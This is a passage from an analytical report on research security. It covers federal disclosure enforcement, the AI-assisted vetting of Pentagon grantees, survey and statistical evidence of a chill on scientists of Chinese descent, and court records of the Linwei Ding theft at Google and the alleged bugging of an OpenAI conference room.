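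In a May update, NIH (2026) described new disclosure training meant partly to reduce "unintentional omissions," so the agency evidently believes that some people get the forms wrong by accident. Its counts do not separate mistakes from lies, though. That distinction matters most for a screen, because someone who forgets an honorary title poses little danger, while someone who repeatedly lies about having a paid laboratory in Wuhan can't be trusted.

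The NIH's caseload peaked in 2019 and has since shrunk. Institutions themselves reported 13 percent of the cases the NIH took up in 2018 and 2019, and 57 percent of those since. The FBI's share fell from 27 to 10 percent. Valdez (2025), in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*, attributes the rise in self-reporting to better awareness and compliance at universities rather than to more interference.

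The fall in the total has at least two plausible causes. Clearer rules may have led scientists to declare their ties or give them up. But the FBI also sent the NIH fewer cases after the early years, and the NIH does not routinely look for hidden ties, so the total could fall even if scientists were no more honest. Regular checks on a random sample of disclosure forms would help to tell these explanations apart.

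Most of the cases concern China and scientists of Asian descent. GAO analyzed 657 of the allegations in January 2026 and found that 570 involved China. Asian scientists came under investigation more often than others, even after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. However, the proportion of cases that ended in a serious violation did not differ significantly by race. Kim's study of economic espionage prosecutions did find unequal outcomes.

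GAO's result is some evidence that NIH officials did not pursue Asian scientists on weaker grounds, but it does not rule out bias in which scientists they examined. If staff read the papers of scientists with Chinese names more closely, they would find real omissions there and miss similar omissions by scientists with posts in Germany or Australia. None of the five agencies that GAO examined had assessed whether its safeguards prevented discrimination.

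### Scientists who lost their posts

Of the 273 scientists whose institutions the NIH contacted, 122 resigned or were dismissed. Institutions kept another 57 on staff but excluded them from NIH grants. About 40 scientists left their jobs for every one convicted in court. The tables do not separate dismissals from resignations, or show how many of those who resigned had another job to go to.

Universities made these employment decisions under their own rules and after their own inquiries, knowing that the NIH could withhold money from them. Scientists reported by their own institutions were more likely to leave (54 percent) than those flagged by NIH staff (35 percent). Institutions may report mainly the worst cases, or they may have already decided to part with someone before they write to the NIH.

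Jane Wu, a professor at Northwestern University's medical school, lost her funding and her laboratory after an NIH investigation, according to The Daily Northwestern, the university's student newspaper. She later died, and her estate has sued the university, alleging discrimination and a role in her suicide. The order of events does not by itself establish why she died. The NIH publishes totals rather than individual files, so readers cannot learn from its figures what investigators alleged against her or whether they found a violation.

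The Daily Northwestern, citing *Science*, reports that the NSF suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 over foreign ties between 2019 and October 2023. Allison Lerner, then the NSF's inspector general, told a House committee in 2021 that hiding a foreign contract was more than a "paperwork error" because it could affect how universities and agencies allocate money. If two funders pay a scientist for the same work, another applicant goes unfunded. This harm would hardly affect a company that gives a tester access to a model rather than a grant.

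Some scientists try to protect themselves by declaring everything. Jiaxing Huang, a materials scientist who left Northwestern for a Chinese university in 2021, described his practice as "comprehensive overdisclosure." He said it made him feel better, though he could not tell whether it made any difference. Overdisclosure also gives officials more harmless ties to review, and some agencies have very few people to review them.

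### Two staff for 27,000 awards

The Pentagon had assigned two staff members to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). The figure comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), which journalists obtained after officials declassified it. The inspector general found that disclosures had gone unchecked because the department had not asked for more staff.

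If those two people had done nothing else all year, they could have spent about nine minutes on each award. Program staff in the military branches also review proposals, but the inspector general found gaps there as well. About 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions in the sample lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, admitted that they had not made the required annual check of whether researchers named in progress reports belonged to banned talent programs.

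Staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found a similar gap. They concluded that the Pentagon did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required measures to reduce a risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research*. If the Pentagon funded a professor on condition that she resign from a Chinese post and nobody checked whether she had, it would be relying on her own report.

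The Pentagon announced automated vetting in January 2026, and its Chief Digital and AI Office has to identify the tools for it. The Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between its research grant applicants and foreign adversaries, according to *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026).

Supporters of automation make a reasonable case for using it alongside human reviewers. David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for security clearances until September 2025, said that automation helps analysts find the important cases among many alerts, which are often duplicates, but he wanted people to judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who campaigns for tighter research security, would use AI for laborious tasks such as comparing the organizations on a disclosure form with government lists. He argued that the Pentagon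 still needs more people who know the languages and the rules, because a machine cannot interpret every suspicious tie.

AI tools have already helped produce mistakes in the House committee's report on Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners. University representatives told C4ISRNET that the report had named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper had only cited work that the American military funded.

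Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said human investigators had made some of the same errors under the China Initiative, such as treating an old tie as a current one. Software that learns from publication records could repeat those errors on a larger scale. The Pentagon says its tools will support human experts, but it does not disclose its criteria or how it weighs them, which makes errors harder for researchers to anticipate or dispute.

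The software's usefulness would depend on its error rate. If it wrongly flagged 1 award in 100, the same two people would have 270 false alarms to clear each year, leaving plenty of time for each case. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10, they would have 2,700 and could spend about an hour and a half on each, which is too little time to obtain a Chinese contract, have it translated and question the university about it. The software also can't check a form that is missing from the file, as many of the Air Force's apparently were.

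The Pentagon also ordered a year-long "damage assessment" of selected research transactions, including cases that the House committee had flagged. The assessment could provide evidence of losses, which the NIH's records lack, because the reviewers are supposed to look for losses as well as omissions. But because they will study suspicious cases, their results could not show how often ordinary grants lead to a loss.

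### Short-term researchers

Checking every form would still miss people who never have to file one, or whose relevant ties are in the past. In October 2026 Digital Science, which sells research-security tools, published an estimate of how many such people there might be. Its analysts searched more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged federal funding, written by about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations, for authors who had also been affiliated with organizations on restricted lists kept by the United States and its allies.

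Over the ten years, 14,549 researchers, or 48.2 percent of those with both kinds of affiliation, had held the American one for two years or less. This implies a total of about 30,000 with both. Digital Science argues that existing disclosure processes may miss the short-term researchers' earlier ties because a researcher's official affiliation during an American appointment is usually the host institution. GAO found that the NIH does not ask about all past affiliations, which supports this argument.

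The company has an interest in finding gaps that its products could fill. Its figures also don't measure wrongdoing. Many visiting scholars leave after a year or two because their appointments end, and an organization may have joined a restricted list long after a researcher left it. The count depends on matching names and affiliations across millions of papers, so it omits visitors who never published and may merge people who share a name.

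Some of the Digital Science analysis's results make the problem look smaller, which makes the analysis more credible. Only 2 percent of the researchers held an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year. The share of federally supported papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 percent between 2018 and 2025. Digital Science proposes that institutions screen everyone the same way, concentrate on sensitive research, and sometimes require a cooling-off period between a restricted post and a sensitive project. It does not recommend broader limits on collaboration.

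Outside testers of AI models are more like these short-term visitors than tenured professors, because their work for a developer may last days and their main employer is elsewhere. A form that records only current posts would therefore be a poor way to screen them.

### The order to 30 universities

On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon tried a faster method than reading individual forms. It told 30 universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with organizations on the Section 1286 list and with groups linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese cultural programs on American campuses. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, a law firm's briefing (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026), says the universities had to assess whether sensitive research was exposed, end problematic partnerships where appropriate and report to the Pentagon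 by August 31.

According to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties*, a university that did not comply risked losing grants from DARPA and the Navy's and Air Force's research offices, a loss that could close whole research groups or departments. The Pentagon did not explain why it chose these 30 universities, which ranged from Harvard and MIT to smaller institutions such as Drake and Bryant.

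Hollingsworth (2026) reports in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped the government develop the first version of the list, and she said most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

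The Pentagon announced on October 19 that all 30 universities had dealt with every listed tie they identified and had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions," according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*. Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organizations that were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for going "above and beyond," and its announcement did not indicate that any of the 30 would lose funding.

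The audits found relationships that the existing rules had left in place. Some were probably agreements between institutions, such as student exchanges, which no professor would have listed as personal support. A form that asks only about the individual will not reveal the employer's ties, which can matter as much as the employee's.

But the number of terminations is a poor measure of danger. A university could lose millions of dollars in grants by keeping a tie the Pentagon dislikes, but it loses little by ending a harmless exchange. With two weeks to decide, administrators had good reason to end ties before assessing their risk. Braverman and colleagues had advised universities not to terminate ties automatically, but to classify the risks and document why they were keeping the safer relationships. The Pentagon's total does not separate listed organizations from unlisted ones, so it can't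 show how many of the 80 actions ended a real risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ordered the audits, has suggested that more universities may face them.

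## What surveys and statistical studies show about the chill

Agency files and court records cover researchers who came under suspicion, but a chilling effect mostly touches people whom nobody has accused. To find it, some social scientists have asked scientists of Chinese descent about their fears and plans, and others have searched publication and grant records for changes in behavior. Most of this work covers the years up to early 2022, before the China Initiative ended and agencies adopted the common disclosure forms.

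### What scientists of Chinese descent told surveyors

The Asian American Scholar Forum, which scholars founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, ran an online survey between December 2021 and March 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which PNAS published in 2023, analyzes the answers of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent. The forum's survey and the PNAS study are one piece of evidence because they use the same data.

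Of those who answered, 35 percent felt unwelcome as researchers in the United States, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 65 percent worried about working with China. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent had considered not applying for more. Although 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues also report that 72 percent did not feel safe, but that figure combines the 51 percent who felt unsafe with the 21 percent who were unsure.

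The forum recruited people through its 55 members and 11 professional associations, so the response rate is unknown. Scientists troubled by the China Initiative were probably more likely to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that both biases would exaggerate the harm. The sample also had a larger share of men and a smaller share of life scientists than the comparable group in census data.

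Two other surveys date from the summer of 2021. The University of Michigan invited 927 members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities to take one. Jenny Lee of the University of Arizona led the other, which went to all scientists with Chinese names at 83 leading universities and to a random sample of their colleagues. The Committee of 100 (2021) worked with Lee on her survey, and the committee's president presented the results as evidence of racial profiling. The table uses a comparison by Xie and colleagues.

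| | Scholar Forum | Michigan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,304 academics of Chinese descent | 295 Asian or Chinese faculty members | 1,060 scientists with Chinese surnames and 889 without |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% |
| Safety | 51% felt unsafe | 59% did not feel safe | 50.7% of Chinese scientists feared US government surveillance |
| Federal money | 34% had considered avoiding grants (45% of past and current grantees) | 28% had considered avoiding grants | 38.4% of Chinese scientists had more difficulty getting funding because of their race, nationality or origin |
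| Leaving | 61% had thought about it | 32.2% had thought about moving to Asia | 42.1% of Chinese scientists said investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay |

The three surveys roughly agree, but they may share a bias, since each relied on volunteers. Only the Arizona survey can show whether Chinese scientists were more afraid than their colleagues. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50.7 percent of the Chinese scientists said they felt considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7 percent of the other scientists.

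With a response rate under 7 percent, frightened people could easily be overrepresented in the sample. If they were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share of Chinese scientists who were afraid would be about 34 percent. For this bias to explain the whole gap between Chinese and other scientists, fear would have to make Chinese scientists nearly eight times as likely to answer and have no effect on whether other scientists answered. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the groups is probably real.

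*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) cites the Arizona survey's finding that 16 percent of scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61 percent, was to keep their distance from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. Chinese American scientists also reported choosing "safer" topics over cutting-edge ones, according to Stanford University (2021).

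Applications to the NSF, a rough check on the stated wish to avoid grants, fell by 17 percent between 2011 and 2020, and by 28 percent among Asian American scientists, according to Xie and colleagues. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the difference between the two declines arose afterward.

### Changes in output and funding

Researchers have also tested for a chill in what scientists publish and which grants they win. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed over time. Suppose citations fell by 15 percent among scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 5 percent among similar scientists without them. Researchers would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to whatever affected only the first group. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

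*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to American life scientists after the NIH began its investigations in 2018. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked at grants and choice of topic across the sciences. Aghion and colleagues studied researchers in China, and Flynn and colleagues compared people by ancestry, inferred from their names.

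| Study | Who is compared | Years | Relative change in the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China, and 78,086 who had published only with other foreign partners | 2015–2021 | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors, and 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other foreign partners | 2014–2023 | 17.5% less federal funding a year, more switching of topics |
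| Flynn and colleagues | US-based scientists of Chinese ancestry, and similar scientists of other ancestry | Before and after 2016 | 2–6% lower output, 7% higher rate of ceasing to publish |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors, and 17,858 who relied on European ones | 2013–2021 | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals |

Jia and colleagues found that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, which is the most obvious rival explanation for the life scientists' decline. Leaving out papers about COVID made no difference. Scientists also lost more citations in fields that depended heavily on NIH money. The pandemic may still have widened the gap in 2020 and 2021, since China's border closure would have hurt Americans with Chinese partners more than those with German ones.

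The 10 percent fall in citations is harder to interpret. The scientists' work may have become less important, or other people may have become less willing to cite it, and Jia and colleagues could not separate the two. Flynn and colleagues found that the American share of references in Chinese papers fell by 4 to 7 percent after 2016. American scientists with partners in China probably have more Chinese readers than other American scientists do, so they could lose citations even if their work was as good as before.

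Li and colleagues measured the fall in federal funding from grants awarded, so their data do not show whether the scientists applied less often, as many survey respondents said they might, or reviewers rejected them more often. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. People of Asian descent made up 64 percent of those who stopped but 56 percent of the group.

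Some scientists changed subjects. Li and colleagues give the example of Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics after prosecutors dropped their case against him. In their data, scientists with Chinese co-authors who kept their old topics lost a significant amount of federal funding relative to the comparison group, while those who switched did not. This doesn't prove that switching protected anyone, since those able to switch may have been stronger applicants to begin with. Switching brought no significant benefit to scientists of Asian descent or to junior scientists. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, those who switched lost even more.

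Researchers in China replaced their lost American co-authors with people who had weaker publication records. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses among the most productive Chinese researchers in fields that Americans dominated. They estimate that without the shock, researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, although the total number of Chinese papers fell by only about 4 percent. These totals are extrapolated from a selected group and are much less certain than the underlying comparison. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that another study with a similar design found a much smaller effect.

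None of these studies isolates the effect of a single policy. The NIH investigations and the China Initiative began within three months of each other, during a trade war and alongside tighter visa rules. Aghion and colleagues explicitly treat all the American restrictions of 2018 as one shock. Flynn and colleagues use 2016 as their starting point because they think anti-Chinese politics mattered before any formal program existed.

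### Scientists who left, and those who never came

Scientists of Chinese origin were returning to China in growing numbers long before 2018. Xie and colleagues counted those who had begun publishing in the United States and later replaced their American affiliation with a Chinese one. They found 490 in 2012, 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, and concluded that the trend sped up after the China Initiative began.

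That conclusion depends on whether one measures growth in numbers or percentages. The yearly number rose by 428 between 2018 and 2021, compared with 347 over the previous three years, but percentage growth slowed from 49 to 40 percent. A trend unrelated to the China Initiative could have produced similar totals. The pattern among life scientists does fit a chill, because after 2019 more experienced life scientists returned while the rate of return slowed among junior ones, and the NIH mainly investigated established grant holders.

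China was also working hard to bring scientists back, and it began rolling out recruitment programs in 2006, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026). Among researchers publishing in a set of highly selective journals, the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from anywhere abroad grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Most Chinese scientists who earn American doctorates still stay in the United States, but the share there five years later has fallen from more than 90 percent in the early 2000s to about 83 percent for recent graduates.

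In the latest count, which is preliminary, researchers at Princeton and Harvard found that 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent gave up American affiliations between 2022 and 2026 for posts in China or elsewhere. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin relays the figure from a Wall Street Journal report. The number alone does not show whether other scientists left at the same rate. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) describes how, by 2025, federal funding cuts were pushing American researchers of many backgrounds toward foreign universities.

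Jun Liu, a Harvard statistician interviewed by the Journal, accepted a post at Tsinghua University shortly before the 2024 election, mainly for personal and professional reasons. The pay was no better, but he could be near his mother and build a new department. After he moved, the chill led him to cancel joint projects with Harvard colleagues, because listing him as a co-author might cause them trouble.

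Flynn and colleagues offer better evidence that the United States was pushing people away, because they looked at where students went. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who enrolled became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The decline extended to ethnically Chinese students from outside China. Better universities and jobs in China would not explain why a student chose Canada or Britain over the United States, though they might explain why one stayed home.

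The figures for AI researchers show more about where people work than why they went there. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the think tank Carnegie China estimated that 40.6 percent of leading AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1 percent three years earlier. The American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. Carnegie China attributes the change largely to Chinese researchers choosing to stay in China, so it could have happened without an exodus from the United States.

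A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford supports that reading. According to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), the study found that China now produces researchers for its most advanced models who have never trained, worked or published abroad, and is also drawing back others who had spent years in America. A chill could still have discouraged some of the homegrown researchers from leaving China, as it seems to have discouraged doctoral students.

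The United States also remains far more attractive to foreigners than China is. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). An AI developer that discouraged scientists of Chinese origin would therefore turn away a large group that still wants to be in the United States.

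AI collaboration between the United States and China has weakened too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by Chinese and American authors. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the number of joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021. That slowdown coincided with the pandemic, so it can't be attributed entirely to research security rules.

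### Whether the lost work was meant to stop

Supporters of research security can answer that the policies were meant to end some of this collaboration. Technical collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which interprets the decline as a sign that the policies are having an effect. The Pentagon now forbids its grantees to work with listed organizations, so a grantee who drops such a partner is following that rule. On this view, the losses that Aghion and colleagues found among China's best researchers might even count in the policy's favor.

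This argument is strongest if the losses fell on sensitive work. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, tested this using the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors. That share fell in every field after 2018, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields with military uses. It fell by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and the health professions. Wagner concludes that the policies were most effective at ending the collaborations that mattered least to security.

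Wagner's data alone don't establish that conclusion. China's yearly output more than doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 1.31 million publications, and most of the growth was in papers without foreign authors. The share with foreign authors would therefore have fallen even if nobody had ended a collaboration. The figures also cover China's partners in all countries, not only the United States. Wagner acknowledges that the data can't be used to attribute any change to a particular policy, or to identify projects that people never started out of fear.

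Two studies of American scientists indicate that some of the chill probably did reach sensitive subjects. Li and colleagues found that those who stopped publishing were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. Jia and colleagues found larger citation losses in fields where Americans and Chinese collaborated most, such as materials engineering and nanotechnology. Neither study shows that the work the chill stopped was dangerous.

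Scientists may also have learned to describe sensitive work differently. In a sample of computer science abstracts, Wagner found that "cryptography" became 63 percent less common in papers with a Chinese affiliation but only 6 percent less common worldwide. "Jamming" became about half as common in the Chinese papers but far more common elsewhere. But words such as "drone" rose much faster in the Chinese papers than in others, so researchers were not hiding every military application. The sample was small and the analysis preliminary. If some researchers do choose milder words, a funder that screens proposals by topic will miss some of the projects it most wants to examine.

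Other losses were plainly unintended. *Pandora's Box* recounts that Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH director, acknowledged that government actions against China had had "unintended consequences" for Asian American and Asian researchers. No security rule was meant to send ethnically Chinese students from outside China to other countries' universities. Jia and colleagues also found in interviews that scientists avoided lawful projects because a reporting mistake might ruin them.

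These studies can measure only the harm the policies do, because they count papers, citations, grants and careers, which don't show any thefts the policies prevented. A government could reasonably accept a 2 percent fall in some scientists' output if the policies prevented serious losses, but estimating that benefit would require other evidence.

### What frightened scientists

In the Scholar Forum survey, 445 people said they intended to avoid federal grants. Among them, 84 percent gave fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms as a reason, and 66 percent feared that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. A mistake on a form is frightening mainly if someone might treat it as a crime, as prosecutors were doing when the survey began, while Gang Chen was still under indictment. The 84 percent may therefore have been reacting more to the prosecutions than to the disclosure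 duty itself.

Everyone who applies for a federal grant has to disclose, yet few scientists without Chinese names said in the Arizona survey that they feared surveillance. This suggests that the duty itself did not cause the fear. Chinese scientists may be more afraid partly because they have more ties to report, and so more chances to make a mistake. Jia and colleagues found that among Americans with Chinese co-authors, Asian and non-Asian scientists lost about the same proportion of citations overall, but Asian scientists lost more on papers that the NIH had funded.

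In the Scholar Forum survey, 42 percent of respondents had received a disclosure inquiry from their university in the previous two years. Xie and colleagues found that these respondents were no more likely than others with similar levels of fear to avoid grants or to consider leaving. This comparison may understate the effect of inquiries, because it would hide any effect that came from making people afraid.

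The chill also reached universities where no case had become public. Jia and colleagues found similar losses among scientists at institutions whose investigations the press had reported and those at other institutions. Of the 12 scientists they interviewed, two had lost NIH funding for several years as a direct result of an investigation. Others had faced no accusation but had to consult administrators repeatedly about rules that kept changing. Several concluded that they could not safely have both American grants and Chinese partners, even though the rules allowed it.

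Among forum respondents who answered the question, 80 percent said their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, but only 3.4 percent said it still did. Scientists who hear mostly warnings and cannot find out which ties are safe may give up all of them.

Some of the fear had little to do with research rules, and a clearer disclosure form would not have removed it. Forum respondents who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian violence almost as often (65 percent) as government investigations (67 percent), and 83 percent of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the past year. Flynn and colleagues found signs of a chill before the China Initiative started.

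On this evidence, the duty to disclose does less harm than the fear of how officials might treat an honest mistake, especially among people who believe officials are watching them in particular. This is an inference, because the studies observed the duty, the investigations and the wider hostility together.

Researchers can now separate the effect of the new rules from that of prosecutions, because the agencies adopted the rules at different times. The NSF began applying the malign-program ban to awards in May 2024, while the NIH made the common forms mandatory only in May 2026. A study could compare scientists who depend on each agency before and after its rules changed. If applications fell after an agency adopted its new rules, with no new prosecutions and no similar fall elsewhere, the rules would be the likely cause.

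## How known leaks from technology companies happened

Studies of the chill measure what research security rules cost. What a rule about foreign ties might prevent at an AI company is harder to judge, because companies seldom publicize their leaks. The best evidence comes from the few that reached the courts. Four cases offer enough detail to compare: a theft of AI secrets from Google, the alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room, a Saudi bribery scheme at Twitter, and a lawsuit in which xAI accuses an engineer of taking files as he left for a rival. Each case raises the same questions:

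- What tie did the person have to whoever stood to gain?
- Would a disclosure form have asked about it?
- Did the person declare it?
- What exposed the leak?

Federal disclosure forms cover grant applicants, not company staff, but they are a useful model because applicants must report most outside ties, even an application to join a foreign program.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later he began copying confidential files, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software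 that Google's data centers use to train large AI models. According to the March 2024 indictment, he pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

Ding had two undeclared business ties in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a start-up there. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, and serving as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach computing power "on par with the international level."

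A federal-style form would have asked Ding about both companies and the application, but its usefulness would have depended on when he had to fill it in. A form at hiring would have found nothing, because the earliest known tie began three years later. If Google had required an update every May, Ding might truthfully have had nothing to report in May 2022. By May 2023 he would have had a company to declare, but the main copying had ended the month before. Only a duty to report new ties as they arose could have produced a warning in time, and only if Ding had complied.

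Linwei Ding's behavior when Google questioned him suggests that he would not have answered a disclosure form honestly. According to the indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that he was uploading files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential Google material in his possession. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned later that month, less than two weeks after downloading the stolen files to his own computer.

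Google's monitoring had caught only one late upload by the time Ding resigned. Days later, the company learned that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing in November, where he presented Zhisuan and was introduced as its chief executive. Google then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier copying. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

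In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Unlike stealing trade secrets, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors argued that Ding meant to help two entities that China's government controlled, and they showed the jury evidence about talent plans.

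| Charge | Jury, January 2026 | Judge, August 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, seven counts | Guilty | Acquitted for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government | Acquittal in place |
| Theft of trade secrets, seven counts | Guilty | Upheld | Sentenced in September; Ding is appealing |

Judge Vince Chhabria called a former Google engineer's theft of AI chip technology for a Chinese startup "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. After the partial acquittal, each remaining count carried up to 10 years in prison. Chhabria sentenced the engineer to 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked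 for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), which cites Reuters.

The State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MiraclePlus ran the conference where Ding gave his talk. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt. The sanctions law covers people who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets, so the government could apply it without proving that Ding worked for Beijing.

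Ding had ties to China, including an application to a state talent program, but the acquittal came because a judge found too little evidence that he meant to serve the state. A screening question limited to foreign governments would have covered only that application, which came late. A question about outside businesses would have covered both of his companies, wherever they were.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

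On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to use it. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

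Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNBC. Jury selection begins on January 20, 2027.

His best-documented foreign tie was public. In February 2025, five months before OpenAI says it hired him, the Saudi venture capital firm RAED Ventures announced that he had become one of its roughly 20 venture partners. His photograph was still on the firm's website after he joined OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026), which relays Fortune's reporting. A federal-style form would have asked about the position. OpenAI would not tell Fortune whether it had allowed him to hold an outside investment role, and it did not provide its conflict-of-interest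 policy, so it is unclear whether he declared the role or whether the company had approved it.

A simple web search would have found the role, but nothing about it would have suggested a hidden recorder. A part-time post at a venture fund is a possible conflict of interest, since a partner could steer the fund toward companies that benefit from inside knowledge. An employer would usually deal with that by setting conditions. Rules built around countries of concern would have given the post no special weight either, because the CHIPS and Science Act does not name Saudi Arabia as one.

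Prosecutors also allege private contacts that a disclosure form would probably have missed. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), their detention memo describes frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new Saudi AI initiative. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly replied that he would wait until his company stock vested. Research disclosure forms ask about positions and expected support, and an informal invitation might count as neither. A security clearance questionnaire also asks about close contacts with foreigners.

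The memo also mentions a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12 and a note called "Riyadh tasks," which included finding an apartment and a job for Alfozan's wife. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight after the arrest. These details are consistent with either a planned escape or an ordinary move home. Alfozan was due to begin parental leave, and his lawyer said the ticket was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

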